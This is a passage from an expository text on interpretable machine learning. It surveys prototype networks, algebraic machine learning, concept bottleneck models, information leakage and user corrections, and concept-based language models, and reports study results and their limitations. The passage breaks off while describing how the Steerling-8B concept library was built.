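Images have no columns for age or asthma. Chen, Li and colleagues (2019), in *This Looks Like That*, proposed a network, ProtoPNet, that classifies a photograph by how closely its parts resemble parts of training photographs. For a bird, the computation runs as follows:

1. An ordinary image network turns the photograph into a grid, for example 7 by 7, with a list of numbers in each cell.
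2. The model compares every cell with each of its prototypes, which are stored lists of the same length. In the bird experiments each of the 200 species had ten.
3. For each prototype, it finds the cell at the smallest squared distance d and computes a similarity of log((d + 1) / (d + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A distance of 0.5 gives a similarity of about 1.10, and a distance of 4 gives 0.22.
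4. It multiplies the similarities by weights and adds them up to get a score for each species. The highest score wins.

Training moves the cells of each image toward a prototype of the right species and away from the prototypes of other species. At intervals, it replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from a real training image of that species, so that the designers can show people a picture of it. The last step adjusts the weights so that most of those linking a prototype to the wrong species move toward zero.

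A person can read the result as a list of matched pictures, each with points. For example, this head resembles that sparrow's head, this wing resembles that wing, and the points add up to a score for the species. Because the similarities produce the score, this explanation has a better claim to faithfulness than a heat map computed afterwards. Chen and colleagues reported losing at most 3.5 percentage points of accuracy compared with the corresponding ordinary networks.

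The word "resembles" can be misleading, because the model measures the distance between lists of numbers, while the reader sees two image patches and supplies the reason they look alike. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that the model's measure of similarity can differ greatly from what people see. They altered a photograph too slightly for people to notice, and a prototype of a bird's head then matched the bird's belly. They also found that JPEG compression, which viewers hardly see, could change the similarity scores considerably. In these cases the arithmetic was still exact, but the description a reader would naturally attach to it was wrong.

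People have trouble with prototypes even when nobody tampers with the image. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested prototype networks and heat-map methods on nearly 1,000 participants. When participants rated how alike each prototype and its matching patch looked, their ratings often disagreed with the model's. Across the study, participants found about 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In a harder task, they saw explanations for four possible answers and chose the right one only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. People seem inclined to accept explanations made of pictures because they can nearly always find something that two patches of bird have in common.

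Later work has tried to bring the model's measure of similarity closer to the reader's sense of it. In *This Looks Like That, Because ...*, Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2021) changed an image's color, texture, shape or contrast and measured how much each change lowered a prototype's similarity score. They could then give a reason for the match, such as "mainly because of the color". This helps the reader, but it adds a post-hoc explanation to a model meant to be understood without one.

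PIP-Net (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) changes the training instead. It shows the network two altered versions of the same patch and rewards it for assigning both to the same prototype, so the network learns to ignore alterations that people also ignore. It also uses fewer prototypes per decision and can leave an image unclassified if it finds no prototypes in it. Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, let people mark prototypes that rely on something irrelevant, such as the background, and retrain the model to avoid them. These methods address differences that a designer or user has thought of, but they don't guarantee that the model will match two different birds for the reason a birdwatcher would give.

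### Algebraic machine learning

The method behind Koch and Fortes Rey's proposal has a structure closer to written rules. *Algebraic Machine Learning* (Martin-Maroto and de Polavieja, 2018) describes how it learns from data without adjusting numerical weights to reduce an error. A trained model has only three layers: inputs, atoms and outputs.

The inputs are simple statements called constants, such as "the top-left pixel is black". An atom is a set of constants, and it is present in an example if at least one of those constants is true. Each output class has its own atoms, and an example belongs to the class if all of them are present.

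Martin-Maroto and de Polavieja illustrate this with images of two by two pixels, which the model has to sort by whether they contain a black vertical bar. The class ends up with four atoms:

- top left or top right is black
- top left or bottom right is black
- bottom left or top right is black
- bottom left or bottom right is black

An image passes all four only if its whole left or right column is black. Ordinary logic reduces the list to this shorter rule, which nobody had written in advance.

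#### How training generates atoms

Training starts with one atom for every constant and one for the class, then works through the examples using an operation called crossing. Suppose one positive image has a black left column and a white right column. The class's atom is not present in this image, so crossing replaces it with four new atoms, each including one of the image's constants: top left black, bottom left black, top right white, or bottom right white. If the next positive image has the colors reversed, it contains none of those four constants, so crossing joins each of them to each of the new image's four constants, making sixteen atoms. These include the four in the finished rule.

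Most of the others are useless or wrong. "Top left is black or top left is white" holds for every image, so it excludes none. "Top left is white or top right is white" would exclude an all-black image, which contains a vertical bar, so a later positive example would force the algorithm to widen the condition. In realistic problems the number of atoms would soon become unmanageable, so the practical version, Sparse Crossing, keeps only enough new atoms to exclude the negative examples and tracks which atoms later steps will need.

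When data follow a compact rule, the method can reveal it. Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman and colleagues (2025), in *Algebraic Machine Learning*, followed the full procedure on 3,375 four-by-four-pixel images in which only the first column was entirely black. The number of atoms grew to about 6,000 and then fell to 51. Seven of these encoded the rule: four for the black pixels in the first column, and three for the white pixel that each other column must contain. All seven had appeared within the first 200 examples.

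However, the form is not always compact. For images of 15 by 15 pixels, the exact rule for "some column is entirely black" needs about 4 × 10¹⁷ atoms. Martin-Maroto and de Polavieja calculate that any 30 of them are enough to keep false alarms to about one in 1,000 if a tenth of the background pixels are black by chance. There are roughly 10⁵²⁹ ways to choose those 30, so two accurate models could easily have no atom in common, and a person who read all of either model's atoms might not recognize the rule.

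#### Constraints written by people

Both the data and people's rules enter the model as statements that one thing includes another. In the image tasks, for example, the researchers specified that brightness values have an order. Crossing never undoes an existing inclusion, and the bookkeeping in Sparse Crossing preserves the statements that something must not be included. Koch and Fortes Rey describe a language, AML-DL, for writing such constraints, and present the possibility of tracing a model's rules back to human policies as one of the method's main attractions.

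The constraints are firmer when the written statements capture more exactly what their writer meant. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, a progress report on the EU project that funded much of this research, lists respecting "hard" human-defined constraints among the project's aims. Martin-Maroto and colleagues are more cautious about their hardest example, in which the method had to find Hamiltonian cycles, closed routes that visit every point of a network exactly once, from a description of the problem alone. They call the constraints in that description soft because some models satisfy every written statement without containing a complete route. In practice, the method usually found a proper route after some training. A hospital that wrote a treatment policy in AML-DL would still have to check that no unwanted model could satisfy its wording.

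#### Accuracy and reading at full size

On a standard set of handwritten digits, the "all atoms present" rule assigned a digit to only about 70% of the test images. For the rest, Martin-Maroto and colleagues chose the digit with the fewest missing atoms, which brought accuracy to 97.6%. Adding a logistic regression that gives each atom a numerical weight for every digit raised accuracy to 98.4%, about the same as the best of 360 ordinary neural networks without image-specific design.

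The weighted version also produced the method's best published results. Méndez and colleagues found that it beat every other method overall, including convolutional networks, which are designed for images, on 12 image datasets with up to 2,000 training examples. With the fewest-missing rule, the method's average rank was only about level with that of LightGBM, a boosted-tree method for tables. Most of the advantage on images therefore depends on a layer of learned weights over many atoms, which removes much of the simplicity that made the method attractive to read.

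In *A Cognitive Load Theory (CLT) Analysis of Machine Learning Explainability, Transparency, Interpretability* (2024), Fox and Fortes Rey examined how hard such models are to read. Their example predicts signs of depression from how people walk, including their speed, arm swing and head posture. A diagram with fewer than 30 atoms was already unreadable, and finished models can have thousands. They also saw people, even some with a computer science background, get confused about what a model written in AML-DL could produce. These are observations rather than results from a controlled experiment, but they come from a co-author of the paper that proposed the method for human-centered explanation.

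In a larger example from *Better than Trees* (2025), Fox and Ricciardo classified more than 50,000 US census tracts by access to healthy food. Their model had 13,000 atoms. They selected about 1,300 of the most relevant and drew 15 of those, five for each class, so the diagram shows about one in 900 of the model's atoms. It suggests, for instance, that a tract with a certain income and population density is a food desert, though they call this version overly simplified. They argue that their structures balance accuracy and complexity better than decision trees do, but their model's accuracy was no higher than the 72% achieved in an earlier machine learning study, and they did not test the diagram with readers. Ricciardo is a consultant for Algebraic AI, the main developer of the method.

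Koch and Fortes Rey deal with the number of atoms by converting them into a shallow decision tree. The standard algorithm, CART, repeatedly picks the yes-or-no question that best separates the classes, and limiting the tree's height keeps the list of questions short. Here each question is whether a particular atom is present. Fox and Fortes Rey built such a tree from 222 cases in the walking data. Its first question is simply whether head posture is above 1.18. But a question lower down uses an atom that is present if head posture is at most 1.21, or above 1.22, or if the height of the right stride is above −0.7. The atom is therefore absent only when head posture is between 1.21 and 1.22 and the stride height is at most −0.7. A patient could understand every term in that question and still not see why the answer is relevant to depression.

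The tree also isn't the original model, so Fox and Fortes Rey classify it as a post-hoc explanation. This leaves it open to Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another.

#### The gesture-typing prototype

Koch and Fortes Rey applied the method to gesture typing, in which the way a person moves changes the look of the text. Their application sends raw position data to the model, which returns the gesture it recognized, its confidence, and the values of the features it used. The application then turns those features into a typeface and style. It could also display speed or acceleration to explain the recognition, or show the user how to move differently to get another style. Either would be the kind of contextual explanation they propose, built from the model's own variables.

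The paper did not test whether the prototype works. It reports no accuracy, no comparison with another kind of model, and no experiment in which people used the explanations. It therefore doesn't show that the explanations helped users control the style, or that the displayed features determined the result. The authors promised an in-depth assessment later. CORDIS's *ALMA*, the project's public record, lists the paper as a 2022 workshop contribution and includes a controlled laboratory experiment on visualization and interaction techniques among the project's planned outputs. The prototype is best taken as an illustration of how model variables could be used to explain a result to a user.

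### When the inputs mean nothing to the reader

According to *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026), a person can work with a model only if its symbols have fixed meanings and are combined in ways the person can reason about. Its example of an unmanageable combination is a rule with a thousand conditions, which is well defined but too long for anyone to take in. A shorter rule doesn't help if its symbols lack fixed meanings.

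In the digit model, for example, most atoms join about ten constants, each of which represents a particular pixel being black or white. Anyone can check such an atom against an image, but it doesn't correspond to a slanted stroke or a crossbar. On average, images of a 7 lacked 11 of that digit's atoms, and images of other digits lacked 1,192. This gap explains how the model tells them apart so reliably, but a person who asked why an image was a 7 would get a list of pixel positions. An additive model of the same images would have 784 curves, one for each pixel, and would be no more informative.

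Additive models and point scores worked well for pneumonia because hospital staff had already recorded each patient's age, breathing rate and medical history. A photograph comes only as pixels, so a model needs another source for concepts such as wings and beaks if it is to use them in a way people can check.

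## Concept bottleneck models

For a concept bottleneck model, people list the concepts that matter, such as wing color and beak shape, and label which ones appear in each training image. The model's encoder learns to detect these concepts from pixels, and its predictor works out the final label from the detected concepts alone. Such models existed by 2009, but neural networks trained to predict the final label directly from the input soon overtook them in accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea with a simple way to convert an ordinary network. One layer gets exactly one unit per concept, and training penalizes those units when they disagree with the concept labels.

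### Three ways to train one

If x is the input, g the encoder and f the predictor, the model computes

ĉ = g(x) and ŷ = f(ĉ)

where ĉ is the list of detected concepts and ŷ is the predicted label. Each training example also has true concepts c and a true label y. A concept loss, L_C, measures how far ĉ is from c, and a label loss, L_Y, measures how far ŷ is from y. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using these losses:

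- *Independent training* fits the encoder by minimizing L_C(g(x), c) and the predictor by minimizing L_Y(f(c), y). The predictor learns from true concepts and receives detected ones only once the model is in use.
- *Sequential training* fits the encoder in the same way, then fits the predictor to the encoder's output by minimizing L_Y(f(g(x)), y). The predictor can therefore learn to allow for the encoder's mistakes.
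- *Joint training* fits both parts at once by minimizing L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λL_C(g(x), c). The number λ sets how much concept errors count. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* tested joint, sequential and independent training on 36,369 knee X-rays and 11,788 photographs of birds. For the X-rays, the model graded osteoarthritis from 0 to 3 using ten concepts that radiologists also use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The typical error (root mean square) was 0.42 with joint and sequential training and 0.44 with independent training, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network. The sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. For the birds, the model chose among 200 species using 112 concepts. It was wrong 20% of the time with joint training and 24% with the other two methods, compared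 with 17.5% for an ordinary network.

The bottleneck models also did better when the backgrounds changed. The researchers pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network got 63% of the test birds wrong, while the bottleneck models got 48–50% wrong. Each concept belongs to several species and so appears against several backgrounds, which makes the background a poor clue to the concept.

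Concept detection looked accurate too. The bird models got about 3% of concepts wrong, compared with 9% for probes fitted to an ordinary network. But the bird labels make this result hard to interpret. Because the original annotations were noisy, Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote for each species, so if most crows in the data have black wings, every crow counts as black-winged. A network could score well on concepts by recognizing the species and supplying its standard features, without detecting wing color in the image. The X-ray labels don't have this problem, because radiologists graded each image separately.

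### Correcting a concept by hand

Since the predictor receives only the concepts, a user who spots a wrong one can change it and let the model recompute its output. This is called test-time intervention. Suppose a model has to tell American goldfinches from yellow warblers using four concepts. Its predictor adds up weighted concept values to get the log-odds that the bird is a goldfinch. The photograph shows a male goldfinch, but glare hides his black cap. With invented numbers, the calculation is:

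| Concept | Weight | Detected value | Contribution | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Black cap | +3 | 0.1 | +0.3 | +3.0 |
| Dark wings | +1 | 0.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Cone-shaped beak | +2 | 0.7 | +1.4 | +1.4 |
| Streaked breast | −2 | 0.3 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Total | | | −0.6 | +2.1 |
| Probability of a goldfinch | | | 35% | 89% |

The model first predicts a warbler. The user can see the cap and raises the cap's value from 0.1 to 1, which changes the prediction to a goldfinch without any retraining. The same calculation explains the mistake, since the model would have recognized the bird if it had detected the cap.

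Such an explanation describes how the model makes its prediction, which may differ from what causes the outcome in the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's value for swelling could still improve its prediction, even though reducing the swelling itself would not change the arthritis.

In their experiments, correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections also helped on the birds, though it took several to raise accuracy much. The independent model gained the most, going from slightly worse than the others with no corrections to the best once all ten X-ray concepts were correct, because its predictor had learned from true concepts. A joint model with λ set to 0.01 on the X-rays got slightly worse when the researchers corrected its concepts.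 When they replaced the X-ray predictor with a simpler, linear one, corrections helped less, although accuracy beforehand was similar, and they could not explain why. Good scores for concepts and labels therefore don't guarantee that a model will respond well to a user's corrections.

No users took part in these experiments. The corrections came from the dataset's own labels, which for the birds were majority votes, so every correction was right by the dataset's standard. Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic for this reason.

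### How many concepts people can check

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how well people recognize concepts. They recruited 125 people online and divided them into four groups. Three groups saw photographs of scenes with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked which ones were present. Their marks determined a weighted sum for each of four scene types, and participants then guessed which type an existing scene classifier had predicted. The sums had the same form as a linear bottleneck predictor, but the researchers had fitted them to the classifier, so the study tested the format rather than a trained bottleneck model.

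| Concepts listed | Present concepts that people recognized | Median time per image | Correct guesses of the model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |

Participants in the fourth group saw only ten example images for each type of scene, without any concepts. They guessed correctly 60% of the time and took 11.6 seconds. Results varied so much between individuals that the advantage of concepts over examples was negligible.

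Of the participants, 82% preferred a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32, but this is only a rough guide, since recognition fell by 11 percentage points between 8 and 16 concepts and by only 4 more between 16 and 32. For intervention, recognition rates matter more than preferences. With 32 concepts on the list, people overlooked more than four in ten of those in the picture. If they had been correcting a bottleneck model, they would have switched off many concepts that the model had detected correctly. The bird model has 112 concepts, but grouping them helps because a user can give the wing color once instead of answering yes or no for every color.

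Another way to reduce users' work is to have them check only the concepts that the model is unsure about. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) propose scoring this approach by the share of cases the model handles minus the average share of concepts a person has to check. One of their test tasks is validating Sudoku boards, with one concept for each of the 27 rows, columns and blocks. A board is valid only if all 27 are, so if a model misjudged each concept 2% of the time, independently, it would reject about 42% of valid boards.

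### Where concepts come from when nobody has labeled them

Labeling concepts is expensive because a dataset with 100 concepts needs 100 times as many annotations as one with a single label. Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed 123 papers on concept bottlenecks published since 2020, and 72 of them used the bird photographs. To apply the design to other data, researchers have looked for concepts that need less labeling or none.

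*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) describes a way to add a bottleneck to a finished network. For each concept, the designer finds a direction in the network's activations. For stripes, this can be the average activations for striped images minus the average for images without stripes. These example images may come from a different dataset. An image's value for a concept depends on how far its activations point in that direction, and the designer trains a new predictor on these values. "Post-hoc" refers only to when the designer adds the bottleneck. The new model computes its output from the concept values, so they are not a post-hoc explanation of that output.

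Some networks can turn a concept into a direction without example images. CLIP, which converts pictures and text to lists of numbers in the same space, can compute a direction from the word "stripes".

Bottlenecks added this way are often considerably less accurate than the original network, according to *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023). One solution is to give the predictor the original activations a as well as the concepts, as in this formula from *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025):

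ŷ = softmax(W[ĉ, a] + b)

Here W and b are learned weights, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The extra input acts as a residual that restores the accuracy, but part of the prediction then bypasses the concepts.

Label-free models replace the human annotator altogether. A language model proposes the concepts, and a model such as CLIP scores how well each one fits each image. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes the steps for chest X-rays:

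1. GPT-4o proposes candidate concepts.
2. A filter removes any that are longer than 50 characters.
3. A version of CLIP trained on medical images compares the rest, and the filter drops any with a similarity above 0.9 to a diagnosis or to another concept.
4. The filter also drops any whose similarity to every training image is below 0.2.
5. The similarity scores for each remaining concept fall into two clusters, which become "present" and "absent".

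*Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) uses a similar filter after prompting GPT-3 for the most important features of 200 activities. LaBo leaves CLIP unchanged and learns only the weights between concepts and classes, according to *Explain via Any Concept* (Tan et al., 2024). The filters remove duplicates and irrelevant phrases, but they don't check whether a radiologist would see the named feature in the images that score highest for it.

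#### What happens to the meaning

Accuracy doesn't reveal whether such concepts mean anything. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced sensible concepts with random strings of letters, and then with terms from Roman law. The models still classified over 85% of images correctly on a 100-class version of ImageNet, a standard image collection. Many recent designs compute the concepts as weighted sums of the activations and the label as a weighted sum of the concepts. Two such steps in a row amount to one:

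W₂(W₁a) = (W₂W₁)a

The predictor can therefore learn whatever an ordinary classifier would have learned from the activations, regardless of the concept names in between. Tapli and colleagues add a nonlinear step to the encoder so that it can't merge with the predictor. However, in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) prove that, under certain assumptions, a predictor can reconstruct the activations exactly from enough random concepts, even through a reversible nonlinear step.

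Schmalwasser and colleagues tested several sources of concept labels on artificial images of single objects with known shapes, colors and textures. They trained bottlenecks on the labels and measured accuracy both with a predictor learned from the model's own concept values and with a fixed rule that is right whenever the concepts are right.

| Source of the concept labels | Concepts correct | Classes correct, learned predictor | Classes correct, fixed rule |
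|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of image | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The learned predictor was almost perfect every time, so its accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. Random labeling errors did little damage because they average out in training, but systematic errors do not. If a labeling model reports a boat whenever it detects water, the "boat" variable learns to respond to water. Grounding DINO was trained on natural photographs, so the artificial images were an unusually hard test for it, and its 4% result is weak evidence of how it would do on birds.

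The choice of labeled images can also change an explanation while the model stays the same. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained one scene classifier with two sets of labeled photographs. The top concepts for a hockey arena were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with the first set, but plaything and road with the second.

They also found that concepts are often harder to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. They scored detectors from 0 to 100%, adjusting for how common each item was. The median score was 2.3% for bird concepts and 65.9% for bird species. The scene "bathroom" scored 43%, higher than any of the top five concepts used to explain it, which included toilet, shower and bathtub. The bird comparison is somewhat unfair because the concept detectors were simple linear ones built on a general-purpose network. But if a network can recognize a bathroom more reliably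 than a bathtub, it probably isn't relying on the fixtures alone to identify the room.

### Leakage: when a variable carries more than its label

Even with careful human labels, a concept variable can carry information that its name doesn't suggest. This concern comes largely from two papers published in 2021. In one of them, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained knee X-ray models with only one concept each. No single concept determines the severity of arthritis, so each model should have done about as well as a predictor that knows the concept's true value. The jointly trained models did much better. For the tenth concept, predicting from the true value gave a typical error of 0.80, while the joint model's error was 0.44, close to the 0.42 it achieved with all ten concepts. That concept's variable must have been carrying information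 about severity beyond the concept's value. Independently trained models showed no such advantage.

Margeloiu and colleagues also used heat maps to see which pixels influenced each bird concept. "Wing pattern" depended on the whole bird, and "leg color" did not depend on the leg. They caution that existing heat-map methods may not suit this purpose, so the X-ray result is the stronger evidence.

Sequential training does not solve the problem, even though the encoder never sees the labels in either sequential or independent training. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). They trained an encoder to detect whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, using images that included neither. The right answer was always no, so the concepts contained no information about whether a digit was odd or even. A predictor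 that received the encoder's two probabilities still classified digits as odd or even correctly 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The extra information came from the size of the probabilities. An encoder might give a sloppy 9 a 3% chance of being a 4 and a round 0 a 0.1% chance. Both round to "not a 4", but the difference carries information about the digit's shape. Much of that information is lost if the encoder passes on only yes or no. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), a model with deliberately uninformative concepts was highly accurate when it used probabilities, but its accuracy fell to nearly 50% when it used yes-or-no values. Rounding doesn't always remove the extra information, though. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together capture a lot about the data.

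Researchers also tried giving the model a spare variable for whatever the named concepts missed. In a test with three independent concepts, they labeled two and left the spare variable to learn the third. It did not do so reliably, and it sometimes encoded information about the two labeled concepts.

#### Measuring it

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage with two quantities from information theory. Entropy, H(y), is the uncertainty about y, in bits. Mutual information, I(c; y), is the amount by which knowing c reduces that uncertainty. True concepts normally say something about the label, so only the excess counts as leakage. For concept i, leakage about the task is

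CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

Leakage between concepts i and j is the corresponding excess in what their variables reveal about each other:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

Both run from 0 to 1. One of their test cases has two concepts and a label that is "yes" if either concept is present. Suppose the concepts are independent, each is present half the time, and the model has learned these values for the first one:

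| First concept | Second concept | Label | Learned value of the first concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | no | 0.1 |
| absent | present | yes | 0.4 |
| present | absent | yes | 0.9 |
| present | present | yes | 0.9 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, the model detects the first concept perfectly. The label has an entropy of 0.81 bits. Knowing whether the first concept is really present removes 0.31 bits, or 38%, of that entropy. Knowing the learned value removes all of it, because the label is always "no" at 0.1 and "yes" at anything higher. Leakage about the task is therefore 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. If the second concept's variable is a clean 0 or 1, the two variables share 0.5 bits of information that the true concepts don't, and the leakage between them is 0.41.

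Suppose the predictor has learned to use only the first variable. For the second row, it correctly outputs "yes". A user sees 0.4, knows that the first concept is absent, and changes the value to 0. The predictor then switches to "no", so an accurate correction has made its output wrong.

Parisini and colleagues found the same effect in trained models. On pictures of three-dimensional shapes, two models identified every concept and label correctly. After the researchers replaced all detected concepts with true ones, the first model remained as accurate as a predictor trained on true concepts, while the second fell 67 percentage points short. The leakage scores distinguished the two models, but the usual accuracy measures could not. Across eight datasets, the correlation between task leakage and this shortfall in accuracy ranged from 0.49 for skin lesions to 0.84 for the shapes. However, the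 scores are calculated from variables singly or in pairs, so they could miss information present only in combinations of many variables.

### The dispute over whether to remove it

Parisini and colleagues treat leakage as a fault. In their example, a model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy using concepts such as tumor grade. If the cancer has spread, the treatment should change, but none of the concepts covers spread. The model may then learn to encode information about the spread in the "tumor grade" variable, and a doctor who corrects the grade would unknowingly erase that information. Parisini and colleagues trace leakage to incomplete concept lists, variables that can hold more information than the concept needs, poorly chosen predictors, and too little weight on the concept loss. Raising this weight, λ, reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it, and beyond a certain point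 the model fails to learn its task properly.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, June 2026) argues that removing leakage is often the wrong goal. Concept lists are nearly always incomplete, because nobody can foresee and label everything that matters. A model can't identify reptiles reliably if "scales" is missing from its list. If the predictor can use only the listed concepts, the model will be inaccurate, and people won't want it. The missing information therefore has to reach the predictor some other way.

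He calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions. In what follows, R is the extra information in the model's concept variables, C̄ᵢ is the part of the variable for concept i that changes when a user corrects it, and the subscript −i means "all concepts except i".

- *Sufficiency*: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The extra information covers everything in the input X that is relevant to the label Y and missing from the true concepts C.
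- *Localization*: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ). What concept i contributes to the label stays in the part that the user can change.

One training method adds a term, L_int, to the loss. L_int is the label loss after every concept is set to its true value, so it trains the predictor to do well on corrected concepts as well as detected ones.

His main test used the bird photographs with only 22 concepts. A strict, independently trained model identified 47.6% of the birds, while a model with the same concepts plus 500 unlabeled variables, trained with L_int, identified 73.3%. The larger model detected the concepts about as well as the strict one and improved when he corrected them. For each species, the two models had an average of 4.3 of their five largest weights in common, nearly as many as two strict models trained from different random starts (4.5). When the larger model was trained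 without L_int, the overlap was only 2.0. He concludes that, by the field's usual measures, the leaky model is no less interpretable than the strict one.

This is good evidence that leakage need not spoil corrections, but weaker evidence about explanations. The gain of 26 percentage points must come from the unlabeled variables, since the two models have the same concepts. Five hundred small weights can add up to a large share of a score even if none is in the top five. A reader who sees only the concepts would then miss much of the reason for a prediction. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a strict model with an incomplete list can't fully explain the label either, and that a partial explanation is still useful. But the strict model's concepts fully account for its own output, even when it is wrong.

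Part of the disagreement arises because "leakage" is used for two different arrangements. In the biopsy example, the extra information is in a variable labeled "tumor grade", so the label is misleading. In the 22-concept bird model, most of it can be in separate, unlabeled variables. Designers could openly report those variables as a residual, with their share of each prediction, as Madsen and colleagues require. Espinosa Zarlenga counts both arrangements as leakage, and his defense also covers models that store the extra information in the concept variables.

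#### When some corrections do harm

L_int measures what happens after a user has corrected every concept, but few users would correct 50 of them. In October 2026, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues examined what happens when a user has corrected only some of the concepts, in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*. The team included Espinosa Zarlenga and Christopher Banerji, who had worked with Parisini on the leakage measures.

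In the goldfinch model, correcting one concept accurately can make the prediction wrong. Suppose the bird is a female, which has no black cap. The model assigns values of 0.3 to the cap, 0.8 to dark wings, 0.7 to the beak and 0.2 to a streaked breast. The log-odds are +0.2, so it correctly predicts a goldfinch, with a probability of 55%. A user notices that there is no cap and sets that value to 0. The probability of a goldfinch drops to 33%, and the model predicts a warbler instead. If the user also corrects the other three concepts, the probability of a goldfinch rises to 62%. Testing the model only with all four concepts corrected would not reveal the error caused by correcting the cap alone.

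Verghese and colleagues define the harm of correcting a set of concepts S as

η(S) = R_S − R_∅

where R_S is the average label loss after correcting those concepts and R_∅ is the loss with no corrections. They prove that a model can satisfy localization exactly, and sufficiency as closely as anyone likes, while corrections do an arbitrarily large amount of harm. The two conditions describe what information the variables hold. They don't determine how the predictor will react to a combination of values it never saw in training, such as a corrected concept alongside extra variables that still reflect the original mistake.

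They then trained models with unlabeled extra variables on 80 sets of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With L_int, correcting every concept reduced the average loss slightly, but in 91.2% of the orders the loss rose above its uncorrected level at least once. Corrections did more harm when the concept set was less complete.

To prevent this, they added another training term, L_mono, which penalizes the model whenever correcting one more concept increases the loss:

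L_mono = average of max(0, loss after one more correction − loss before it)

With both terms, harmful orders fell to 51.4%, and the average worst harm fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy stayed at about 78%.

The 91.2% figure counts any increase in average loss as harm, however small, so it sounds worse than it is. But a small average increase can hide corrections that make the model's predictions much worse for particular birds. The experiment also chose concepts at random and always corrected them accurately. Real users would pick the concepts that look wrong to them, and they might make mistakes. In Ramaswamy's study, people given a list of just eight concepts missed more than a quarter of those in the picture.

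## Language models trained with human concepts built in

A language model has to predict the next word of any text, whether it is a recipe, a court ruling or a Python script. That word can depend on the subject matter, grammar, spelling conventions, an open bracket, or a character's name from pages earlier, and nobody could list concepts for all of this. A bird classifier only has to distinguish 200 species, and 112 concepts can cover much of what separates them. With only 22 concepts, a strict bottleneck identified fewer than half the birds, and any list of concepts for text would fall much further short. Designers therefore give language models an unlabeled channel beside the named concepts, and then have to keep information about the named concepts out of it.

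### CB-LLM: a few concepts and an adversary

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2025) built human concepts into language models on a small scale in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*. Their design, CB-LLM, adds two parallel layers just before the output of an existing language model. One layer has a unit for each named concept, and the other has unlabeled units. For news articles, the named concepts were world, sport, business and technology.

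The unlabeled layer might also learn to represent sport, in which case switching off the "sport" unit would barely change the text. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues used adversarial training. They trained a small classifier to detect the concept from the unlabeled layer, while training the layer to make the classifier's predictions uncertain. The resulting models recognized concepts about as accurately as ordinary fine-tuned ones, and turning up a concept produced matching text much more often than in versions trained without the adversarial step.

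Better steering is good evidence that less information was bypassing the named units, although an adversary removes only what its classifier can detect. The list of concepts is a larger limitation. The Guide Labs team considers such lists far too narrow for a model trained on web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers.

### A library of 33,732 concepts

Their own model, Steerling-8B, has 33,732 named concepts. They found no existing library that was broad enough, so they built one in four steps:

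1. *Tag the text.* They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, mostly of about 150 tokens. A language model from the company Mistral gave each chunk 10 to 15 short tags. A passage about finding rare Pokémon, for instance, got "video-games", "informational-guide", "neutral" and "streaks". This produced about 14 million different tags.
2. *Group the tags.* An algorithm sorted the tags into 80,000 clusters by meaning. The team discarded about 17,000 clusters whose tags didn't belong together.
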